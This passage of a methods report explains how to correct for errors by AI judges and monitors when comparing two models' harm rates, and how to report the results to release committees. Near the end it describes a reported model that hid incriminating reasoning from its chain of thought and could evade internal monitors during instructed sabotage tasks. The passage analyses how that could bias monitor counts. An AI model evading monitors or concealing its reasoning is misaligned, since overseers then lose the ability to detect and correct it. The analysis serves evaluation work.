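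The damage is much greater with a weak judge. Fiedler corrected both models' biology results using only the labels for Qwen 2.5's answers. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but it scored 12.7 points lower when Mistral Large was the judge. Mistral Large's J on Qwen 2.5 was 0.38, so the correction moved the gap to −33.0 points, with an interval from −49.3 to −19.4. With the other judge, Gemma 4, the gap went from −11.5 to −21.8. Both judges had already reversed the ranking, and the correction made the wrong ranking look more decisive.

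Labels from both models removed the false confidence but did not produce a good estimate. Correcting with each model's own error rates gave a gap with Mistral Large of −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to 52.8. With half as many labels per model, PPI++ gave an estimate of 14.9 points, which was in the right direction, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 narrowly missed the true value. When the judge is this weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, which probably favoured Gemma 3 by chance.

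Checking beforehand whether J differed between the models would not always have prevented the mistake. In mathematics, the interval for that difference included zero for both judges. Yet with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction estimated a true gap of 0.3 points as −8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

Developers are most tempted to reuse labels when a new version replaces one they already have labels for. When Li did this with coding agents, the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse, and in 35% of all comparisons it produced a success rate below 0% or above 100%. Noise could explain some of this, since the correction also divides sampling error by J. But when Li simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the error by about 1.5 or 1.7 on average, depending on the type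 of simulation. In the real data the factor was 5.2, higher than in any of the simulations.

A tester can make borrowed error rates safer to use by measuring them within groups of similar outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest, for example, separate rates for short and long responses. This would correct for a judge that mistakes long refusals for compliance, provided it treats all long refusals alike, but not for a pattern in the new model's outputs that nobody has noticed.

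### Sizing the sample from the tipping point

The tipping point helps a tester decide how many labels are enough. When harm is rare, the threat is a difference in false-positive rates, so the sample should be large enough to measure a difference of the size that would change the conclusion. If the false-positive rates are f on A and g on B, and the difference that matters is d, the 95% interval has a half-width of d when

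harmless outputs per model = 1.96² × [f(1 − f) + g(1 − g)] / d².

For the gap to be zero with B as the anchor, f is 4.05%, g is 2% and d is 2.05 points, so the formula gives about 530. The other targets from the tipping-point analysis need more.

| Target | Difference in false-positive rates | Labelled harmless outputs per model |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected gap is zero | 2.05 points | 530 |
| The corrected gap falls to 1 point | 1.21 points | 1,330 |
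| The 95% interval for the corrected gap touches zero | 0.67 points | 3,900 |

The last figure exceeds the 2,000 outputs in the test. If the conclusion depends on such a small difference, the tester would need a larger test as well as more labels.

The figure of 530 labels per model is a minimum, because if the true difference were exactly 2.05 points, the interval would exclude zero only about half of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,090 labels per model. If both rates were really 2%, 530 labels per model would rule out a 2.05-point difference about two-thirds of the time. A tester who cares only about these 2,000 outputs, and not about the models' future outputs, needs only about 420 labels per model, because the sample then covers a substantial share of the outputs being compared.

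A random sample of this size would contain only about 13 harmful outputs from B, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* describes the same problem with software that searches medical records for a disease. If 2% of patients have the disease, a random sample of 500 contains about ten cases. Even if the software finds nine of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 60% to nearly 100%. The paper suggests including more of the patients whom the software has flagged.

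### Reviewing every flag

A tester can go further and have experts review all 200 outputs that the judge flagged in the running example. Every false positive is a flagged output, so this review finds all the false positives in the test, with about a fifth of the labels that the random sample needs.

If experts confirm 82 of A's 120 flags and 41 of B's 80, the false positives drop out of the comparison. The confirmed harm rates are 4.1% and 2.05%, and the 95% interval for the gap, allowing for sampling error, is about 1.0 to 3.1 points. This is narrower than the interval for the original judged gap because the false flags had added noise as well as possible bias.

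The review would also have shown if the difference between A and B was an artefact of the judge's errors. If the judge's false-positive rate had been 4.05% on A and 2% on B, experts would have confirmed only about 41 of A's flags. Reviewing a random 40 of all A's flags would usually be enough to tell a real difference from this artefact, since about 27 would be harmful if the difference were real, compared with about 14 if it were not.

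The gap can now close only if the judge missed 41 more harmful outputs from B than from A. The models would then have equal numbers of harmful outputs. Because the judge caught twice as many of A's, its sensitivity on A would have to be exactly twice its sensitivity on B, for instance 0.85 and 0.425. This ratio no longer depends on the choice of anchor.

A twofold difference in sensitivity is unlikely with a judge that catches most harm, but the tester can check. In Fiedler's biology test, the sensitivities differed by a factor of about 1.3. In Li's customer-service test, GPT-6 Sol recognised GPT-4o's successes about three times as often as Claude's, but it rejected most successes from both agents.

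The check needs labels only on B's unflagged outputs, since any harmful outputs the judge missed from A would widen the gap. Among B's 1,920 unflagged outputs, 41 misses would be 2.1%. If experts label a random 140 and find nothing harmful, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.1% of the 1,920 are harmful. If they find one harmful output, they need to label about 220 in total for the same conclusion. The whole exercise then takes 340 to 420 labels, compared with more than 1,000 to measure the false-positive rates on both models by random sampling.

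The experts should not know which outputs the judge flagged, because they may confirm too many if they do. Mixing in the unflagged outputs, including some from A, helps hide the judge's flags. Removing the models' names helps too, although an expert may recognise a model's style.

The tester also has to weight the labels correctly. If experts review all 80 of B's flagged outputs but only 220 of its 1,920 unflagged ones, each unflagged output in the sample represents almost nine. Suppose the experts confirm 41 of the flags and find one missed harm. The estimated sensitivity is 41 / 49.7, or 82%, if the missed harm counts as nearly nine, but 41 / 42, or 98%, if it counts only once. Epidemiologists call this error verification bias. To avoid it, the tester has to sample at random within each combination of model and verdict, and weight each group by its size.

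### From error rates to predictive values

Reviewing flags amounts to a different way of describing the judge. Instead of sensitivities and false-positive rates, the tester works with predictive values, the probabilities that an output is harmful given the judge's verdict. For each model,

harmful outputs = flagged outputs × share of flags that are harmful + unflagged outputs × share of unflagged outputs that are harmful.

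Greenland's priors on predictive values suit this situation because the experts labeled outputs from the same two models. They measured two of the four predictive values, 68% for A's flags and 51% for B's.

The tester needs priors only for the other two, the shares of unflagged outputs that are harmful. Suppose the prior for B's share is lognormal, with a median of 0.4% and a 95% range from 0.1% to 1.6%. Even if the judge missed no harmful outputs from A, B's share would have to exceed 2.1% to close the gap, and the probability of that is about 0.9%. This calculation leaves out sampling error, which the tester can add by resampling the outputs as before.

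Greenland builds his priors from a model of the odds that a case is positive. One parameter describes how much a positive record raises those odds, and another describes how much that increase differs between the groups. In the running example, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 280 for both language models. The judge's error rates can still differ between them, because a judge that is stricter on one can have the same multiplier with more false positives and fewer misses. Greenland's model therefore needs a separate parameter for the difference in harm between the two language models' unflagged outputs.

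### When the experts are wrong

All of these methods treat the expert's label as the truth. Lee and colleagues say so, and assume that experts agree or have a rule for settling disputes. But experts do not always agree. In the website data Li used, two experts agreed on 89.3% of the 84 attempts they had both labelled.

For rare harms, a high agreement rate can be misleading, since two experts who call nearly everything harmless will nearly always agree. The tester should look instead at the outputs that at least one expert considers harmful, and check whether the conclusion holds under different rules for settling disputes. Suppose both experts confirm 70 of model A's flagged outputs and 33 of model B's, while at least one expert confirms 94 of A's and 49 of B's. The gap is 37 outputs if both experts must confirm the harm and 45 if one is enough, so the disagreement hardly affects the comparison,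 though it does affect each model's harm rate.

Disagreement among experts is a smaller problem than experts who err more often on one model than on the other. Li acknowledges that if the reference labels are wrong more often for some agents, part of the judge's apparent differential error comes from those labels. For example, long refusals that mislead a judge may also mislead a tired expert.

The tester can also calculate a tipping point for the experts. Suppose the models are equally harmful and each has 41 harmful outputs among its flags. To produce the counts of 82 and 41, the experts would have to wrongly confirm 41 of A's 79 harmless flagged outputs, or 52%, and none of B's 39, so equal error rates could not explain the gap. With random samples of 500 outputs, the experts could create the whole gap by wrongly labelling 12 of A's 488 harmless outputs, or 2.5%. A flag review is therefore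 much less vulnerable to occasional mistakes, though experts will make more mistakes on flagged outputs because they are harder to label.

A second opinion is most useful where the expert and the judge disagree. In Li's coding study, another language model reviewed a sample of the reference labels. It disputed 49% of the labels where the tests had passed a patch that most judges rejected, but only about 3% where the tests and all the judges agreed. However, rechecking only the disagreements would create a new bias, because any changed label would move towards the judge's verdict and make the judge look more accurate. The tester should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, as Li did.

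### What bias analysis still has to do

Expert labels should replace assumptions about false positives whenever experts can review the flagged outputs. In a comparison like the running example, 200 labels would settle the main question, so there is little reason to argue at length about priors. Bias analysis is still useful in several situations.

One use of tipping-point analysis is before the labelling, to decide which outputs experts should review. Here it showed that false positives were the main threat, so reviewing the flagged outputs was a better use of experts' time than reviewing a random sample. In a jailbreak test where most attacks succeed, the same calculation would favour reviewing the outputs that the judge passed as harmless.

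Analysts also have to rely on assumptions about the judge when nobody can label the outputs. Outsiders who read a developer's published comparison usually have only the rates. Even the developer may be unable to show private conversations to experts.

Random labelling is also impractical for very rare harms. In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor, some harms appeared in about two replies in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than two in 10,000 unflagged replies were harmful, experts would have to read about 15,000 of them and find no harm. Experts can still review the replies the judge flagged, but the tester needs a prior for the judge's sensitivity.

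A small number of labels may hardly change the prior. With 100 labelled harmless outputs per model and false-positive rates near 2%, the judge would wrongly flag about two outputs from each model. The log odds ratio estimated from these labels would have a standard deviation of about 1.0, compared with 0.4 for the starting prior. Combining the two would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.37, so the result would still depend mostly on the prior. With 500 labels per model, the combined standard deviation would fall to 0.30.

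Labels also go out of date when the developer releases another version of the model. Until experts have audited the new outputs, the old labels can only inform a prior about the judge.

Some comparisons justify neither expert labels nor bias analysis. Greenland considers bias analysis unnecessary when the ordinary interval is too wide to support a useful conclusion. If A had 85 flags and B had 80, the 95% interval for the judged gap would run from about −1.0 to 1.5 points, and the tester would do better to run a larger test first.

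## How should the results be reported to people who must decide?

A tester who publishes two judged harm rates and explains how the judge produced them does not strictly need a bias analysis. The need arises when somebody draws a conclusion from the difference between the rates. In their 2014 guidance, Lash and colleagues call bias analysis advisable when researchers draw conclusions from a modest association, and essential when a report recommends an action and biases that the field takes seriously could change the decision. If a release committee relies on a comparison that the tester offered only as a description, someone still has to analyse the judge's errors before the committee decides.

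Their example of when bias analysis is essential is the studies of power lines and childhood leukaemia. Some groups were calling for costly measures, and the bias analysis weakened the case for those measures. If nobody has to act at once, such a result can justify collecting better evidence and help researchers choose what to collect.

As a rough guide for regulators, Lash and colleagues also say that conventional statistics often look more decisive than they are when the lower limit for a relative risk is above 1 or the upper limit is below 2. Both conditions hold in the running example, where the 95% interval for the ratio of judged rates runs from 1.14 to 1.98. If, as before, the committee will hold back model A only if its true harm rate is more than 1 point above B's, a difference of about 1.2 points between the judge's false-positive rates for the two models would change the decision.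 The tester should therefore give the committee a bias analysis.

Admitting that the judge is imperfect is no substitute for estimating how much its errors could change the result. IARC, the cancer research agency, encourages researchers to replace such remarks with quantitative estimates. Lash and colleagues complain that journal reviewers too readily excuse a study's flaws once the authors acknowledge them. Researchers have little incentive to widen their own intervals, so whoever controls publication, which for a model release is the committee, has to require these estimates.

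### What the committee should receive

The tester's report should open with a question the committee would recognise, such as how much higher A's harm rate would be than B's if experts had labelled every output. Ackerman, Gan and colleagues (2026) framed their problem this way in *Quantitative bias analyses to address measurement error in time-to-event endpoints*. They studied patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, whose clinics checked for progression less regularly than a clinical trial would. They asked how long these patients would have gone without progression if doctors had assessed them to trial standards.

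They had no patients assessed both ways, and their statistical models needed parameters that few doctors could estimate directly. So they started from simpler assumptions, for example that clinics detect half of all progressions one or two months late, and used simulation to convert these into the parameters. A committee can judge such assumptions, just as it can assess "one more false flag per 100 harmless outputs" more easily than a standard deviation on the logit scale.

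For the running example, the report could contain the following. The simulation results use the earlier normal approximation.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and threshold | Hold back A if its true harm rate is more than 1 point above B's |
| Uncorrected result | 120 and 80 flags, each from 2,000 outputs; judged gap 2.0 points, 95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3 |
| Tipping values, with equal sensitivity | False-positive rate 1.2 points higher on A for the threshold, 2.05 points higher for a zero gap |
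| Evidence on their plausibility | The threshold needs odds of a false flag about 1.6 times as high on A; two of Fiedler's eight comparisons of similar models were at about that level or above |
| Priors and their sources | False-positive rates: four flags on 200 harmless outputs from other models. Correlation of 0.8 between A and B: assumed. Sensitivity of 0.85 on both: assumed |
| Main result | Corrected gap 2.4 points, 95% simulation interval 0.1 to 4.7; above 1 point in 89% of draws |
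| Inadmissible draws | About 9%, nearly all because the false-positive rate on B exceeded its judged rate |
| Result under a rival prior | If the judge over-flags A by one point: gap 1.2 points, interval −1.0 to 3.5; above 1 point in 58% of draws |
| Materials | Code, random seed and the judge's verdicts on each prompt |

The row on priors includes the word "assumed" because a reader who saw only "based on expert labels" would think the 200 labels had also supplied the correlation. Lash and colleagues also ask analysts to explain each choice, including why they rejected reasonable alternatives.

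They recommend including one worked calculation. The earlier draw, in which false-positive rates of 3.0% and 2.2% gave corrected harm rates of 3.7% and 2.2%, would do because a committee member can check it by hand. They also want researchers to report every bias analysis they completed, not just the interesting ones. A tester who tried four priors should report four results, in an appendix if necessary.

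A tornado diagram can show how much each source of uncertainty matters, with one horizontal bar per source and the widest at the top. In the running example, sampling error and the uncertain difference in false-positive rates each move the corrected gap by about ±1.6 points. A difference in sensitivity with a standard deviation of five points moves it by only about ±0.4, so the committee can see that it has little reason to spend time debating sensitivity.

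Publishing the code lets others try their own assumptions. When researchers cannot share their data, Lash and colleagues say they should at least offer to rerun the analysis with credible changes that others suggest, and report the results in full. A developer with confidential outputs could make the same offer to an outside evaluator.

### A summary for the committee

Most committee members will read only the summary. For the running example, it could say:

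> The judge flagged 6% of model A's outputs as harmful and 4% of model B's. Given the stated assumptions about the judge's errors, A's true harm rate is about 2.4 percentage points higher than B's (95% simulation interval 0.1 to 4.7). In 89% of simulations, the gap exceeds the committee's 1-point limit. The main uncertainty is whether the judge wrongly flags A more often. If it wrongly flags one more harmless output in every 100 from A than from B, the gap is about 1.2 points, and 58% of simulations exceed the limit. If it wrongly flags two more, the models are about equally harmful. Nobody has measured the judge's errors on A or B. Experts could resolve most of this uncertainty by reviewing the 200 flagged outputs.

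The first sentence uses "flagged" because 6% and 4% are rates based on the judge's verdicts, and "6% of A's outputs were harmful" would present those verdicts as the truth. The second sentence adapts a preface that Lash and colleagues recommend for any restatement of the results, "given the methods used and the assumptions of the analysis". Without it, the interval would seem to come from the test alone.

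"In 89% of simulations" is more accurate than "there is an 89% chance", though clumsier. The 89% is the share of simulations in which the assumptions led to a gap above the limit. The committee can treat it as its own probability only if it accepts those assumptions, including the implicit one that large and small true gaps were equally likely before the test.

The next sentences give the tipping points in terms of outputs and describe what happens before they are reached. The committee can see which number is least secure from the statement that nobody has measured the judge's errors on these models. The last sentence names a specific piece of work. Lash and colleagues remark that general calls for more research are of little use, but that a bias analysis can identify the measurement that would help most.

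The summary does not use the words "significant", "robust" or "confirmed". "Significant" refers only to random error, and "robust" and "confirmed" mean little until the reader knows which errors the tester considered. The summary also does not recommend holding A back, because that decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### How readers misread the results

A committee used to confidence intervals will probably read the simulation interval as one, even though the same verdicts can produce very different simulation intervals depending on the assumed correlation between the judge's error rates on A and B. Greenland (2021), in *Dealing With the Inevitable Deficiencies of Bias Analysis*, argues that nobody should treat such intervals as valid assessments of uncertainty. He calls them "only example analyses" that follow from often questionable assumptions, and says the same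 of conventional intervals.

Example analyses are still informative when the committee sees several of them and knows which assumption differs between them. Greenland's warning applies fully to a single interval reported without alternatives.

A different label helps readers distinguish intervals that include systematic error from ordinary confidence intervals, but it can also mislead. The cohort study *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* combined random and systematic error into what it called 95% "total error" intervals. Its bias analysis covered only misclassified screening status and two confounders, so "total" is an overstatement. A tester should use "simulation interval" and list the errors it includes.

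The opposite mistake is to treat a margin of sampling error as the total uncertainty. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives Claude Opus 4.1 an overall harmless response rate of 98.76%, with a margin of ±0.29 points. Three more false flags per 1,000 harmless responses would lower that rate by about the full margin, but the margin doesn't account for such errors if it reflects only sampling error.

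Readers may also take a distant tipping point as proof that a result is real. *Conversion hepatectomy and survival in initially unresectable hepatocellular carcinoma* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of patients whose liver cancer was at first inoperable. After other treatment, those who had surgery had a 59% lower rate of progression or a related event than those who did not (hazard ratio 0.41). To explain this away, an unmeasured confounder would have to be associated with both surgery and the outcome by a factor of at least 4.3 each, which sounds unlikely.

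Surgeons operate on patients whose tumours have responded to treatment and whose livers still work well, so these patients may differ greatly from those who do not have surgery. Under the most extreme of three scenarios that Zhao and colleagues specified in advance, the median corrected hazard ratio was 1.02, which means no benefit. For overall survival, the correction moved the hazard ratio from 0.33 to 0.82. They concluded that the association was robust to moderate but not extreme assumptions about confounding, and did not attribute it to surgery alone. This is a good model for a safety report, except that the abstract does not say how strong "moderate" and "extreme" confounding are. A committee needs those numbers next to the labels.

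In a model comparison, the choice of anchor can also make the tipping point distant, as it did in the running example when A was the anchor.

A near tipping point does not refute a result. The calculation shows that 13 extra false flags would make the gap statistically insignificant, not that the judge produced them, so it does not give someone who wants to release A grounds to dismiss the test. Lash and colleagues recommend against using a bias analysis to settle whether a bias explains a result, because the answer depends on assumptions that we cannot verify from the data.

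### The same result can support different decisions

Suppose two committees receive the same summary. One is deciding whether to offer model A to teenagers, and the other whether to let the company's engineers use it. Each committee could err by releasing A when the true gap exceeds 1 point, or by holding A back when the gap does not.

Let p be the probability that the gap exceeds 1 point. The expected loss from releasing A is p times the cost of a wrongful release. The expected loss from holding it back is (1 − p) times the cost of a needless delay. Holding A back is therefore the cheaper choice when

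p > cost of needless delay / (cost of needless delay + cost of wrongful release).

Suppose the first committee considers a wrongful release ten times as bad as a needless delay. It should then hold A back whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The second committee's users are trained and it urgently needs the model, so it considers a needless delay twice as bad as a wrongful release. It should hold A back only if p is above 2/3, or about 67%.

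| Committee and assumption about the judge | p | Expected loss if released | Expected loss if held back | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers, main analysis | 0.89 | 8.9 | 0.11 | Hold back |
| Teenagers, judge over-flags A by one point | 0.58 | 5.8 | 0.42 | Hold back |
| Engineers, main analysis | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.22 | Hold back |
| Engineers, judge over-flags A by one point | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.84 | Release |

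Each committee's losses are in units of the mistake it considers less serious, so the two committees' figures are not comparable. If both committees believe that the judge over-flags A by a point, they should make opposite decisions, even though neither has misread the evidence.

The dispute about the judge, and therefore the choice of prior, matters only to the second committee, because the first would hold A back under either assumption. Expert review of the flagged outputs could change the second committee's decision. If that committee accepts the one-point shift, releasing A has an expected loss of 0.58 units, so perfect knowledge of the true gap would be worth up to 58% of the loss from a wrongful release. The review would be worth less because it leaves some doubt, but 200 labels would probably cost little by comparison.

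Prior beliefs about the models can matter as much as beliefs about the judge. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, the prior for the true gap between such models was centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point. With that prior, p is about 0.52 even if the judge has no expected bias against A. The engineers' committee would then release the model, but the teenagers' committee would still hold it back.

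The calculation treats a gap of 1.1 points the same as a gap of 5. If larger gaps do more harm, the committee should average the excess over 1 point across all the draws, counting draws below the limit as zero. This average is about 1.5 points in the main analysis and 0.6 if the judge over-flags A by one point, a proportionally larger drop than the fall in p from 0.89 to 0.58. The committee can calculate it only if the tester supplies the draws, not just a single probability.

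Testers should also keep the consequences of a wrong decision out of their priors. A cautious tester might choose a prior that makes A look worse because a wrongful release would be so harmful, but that harm is not evidence about the judge's false-positive rate. The tester should estimate p as accurately as possible and leave the committee to decide how much risk to accept.

### How a bias analysis can mislead

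A committee that asks for a bias analysis may receive a bad one. In *Bias Analysis Gone Bad*, Lash, Ahern and colleagues (2021) examined three published examples, one for each common type of bias. The examples lacked a clear bias model, a worked calculation and code. Their parameter values were poorly chosen, and they did little to explore the range of uncertainty. Lash and colleagues thought most misuse was probably unintentional, but warned that unfamiliar methods also give people an opportunity to mislead.

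Two commentaries followed. Greenland questioned the word "suboptimal", arguing that a statistically optimal analysis of a typical population study is practically impossible with or without a bias analysis, and that analysts can at best follow good practice and use the available information. He agreed with the general criticism and called for better ways to judge the distributions that analysts assign to bias parameters. *Toward Better Bias Analysis* (2021) reworked one of the three examples and recommended exploring the bias parameters and the quantity of interest jointly. *Lash et al. Respond to "Better Bias Analysis" and "Toward Better Bias Analysis"* (2021) answered both commentaries.

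The tester can easily apply the joint approach here by plotting every accepted draw, with the difference in false-positive rates on one axis and the corrected gap on the other. Committee members can use this plot without accepting the tester's prior. A member who thinks the judge treats the models equally would read off a gap of about 2.4 points. One who expects the false-positive rate to be half a point higher on A would read off 1.8, and one who expects it to be two points higher would read off about 0.1.

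Greenland's objection is a reason not to expect perfection, but it does not excuse basic faults. A developer could report that "a probabilistic bias analysis with 100,000 simulations confirmed the difference" after drawing one false-positive rate in each simulation and applying it to both models. The interval would be 0.8 to 4.1 points, and more than 99% of draws would show A as worse. All of that confidence would come from assuming there is no differential error. The number of simulations would make the claim sound stronger without adding information about the judge.

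Decision-makers can spot this problem by asking how large a difference the prior allows between the judge's false-positive rates. In the main analysis, the 95% range is about 1.4 points in either direction, which includes the 1.2-point difference that would bring the gap down to the committee's limit, but not the 2.05-point difference that would remove the gap. The prior in the developer's version allows no difference.

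Analysts can also mislead by choosing which errors to examine. Lash and colleagues warned in 2014 that selecting biases by their expected direction will lead to biased conclusions. A developer who hopes to release A may list every reason the judge might over-flag it and never ask whether the judge misses some of its harm. A bias analysis also cannot repair selective reporting. If a developer ran five judges and published the most favourable comparison, correcting that judge's errors would not reveal the other four results. The report should therefore list every judge and prompt set the tester tried.

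Favourable and unfavourable results need equal scrutiny. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. A developer has more motive to look for grading errors in a result like that than in one that makes its new model look safer.

### What a bias analysis would add to a system card

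The GPT-6 Astra card, which OpenAI published in September 2026, contains a favourable comparison of this kind. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI discloses much that is relevant to its safety comparisons. It gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests. It warns that its benchmark of challenging conversations is deliberately difficult, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A committee could not, for example, multiply a gap on that benchmark by the number of daily users to predict how many people would receive harmful replies. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable, and that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the alignment results show.

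OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When instructed to carry out certain sabotage tasks, GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. If the flags in the coding simulation depended partly on written reasoning, the monitor's sensitivity may have been lower for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be a differential error.

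A tipping-point calculation would show how much lower the monitor's sensitivity to GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour would have to be for the two models to have misbehaved equally often. If every flag were correct, the monitor would have to catch GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour twice as often as Astra's, for instance 80% of cases against 40%. An equal number of false flags for each model would raise the required ratio. Suppose, with invented counts, that Sol received 200 flags and Astra 100, and that 40 of each were false. The monitor would then have caught 160 real cases from Sol and 60 from Astra, so its sensitivity would have to be about 2.7 times as high for Sol.

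Such a large difference seems unlikely on ordinary coding tasks. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and its other alignment evaluations also favour GPT-6 Astra. A smaller difference is more plausible and would still matter. If every flag were correct and the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour and 60% of GPT-6 Astra's, the new model would misbehave about two-thirds as often as the old one, not half as often.

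OpenAI could investigate this without labelling 54,000 tasks. Experts could review the flagged tasks from both models to remove false positives. The company could also rerun the monitor on each model's actions alone, with the written reasoning hidden. If GPT-6 Astra still received about half as many flags, its less revealing reasoning would be unlikely to explain the improvement. If the two counts moved much closer together, a committee would have reason to doubt the original ratio and to ask for expert labels on a sample of the unflagged tasks.
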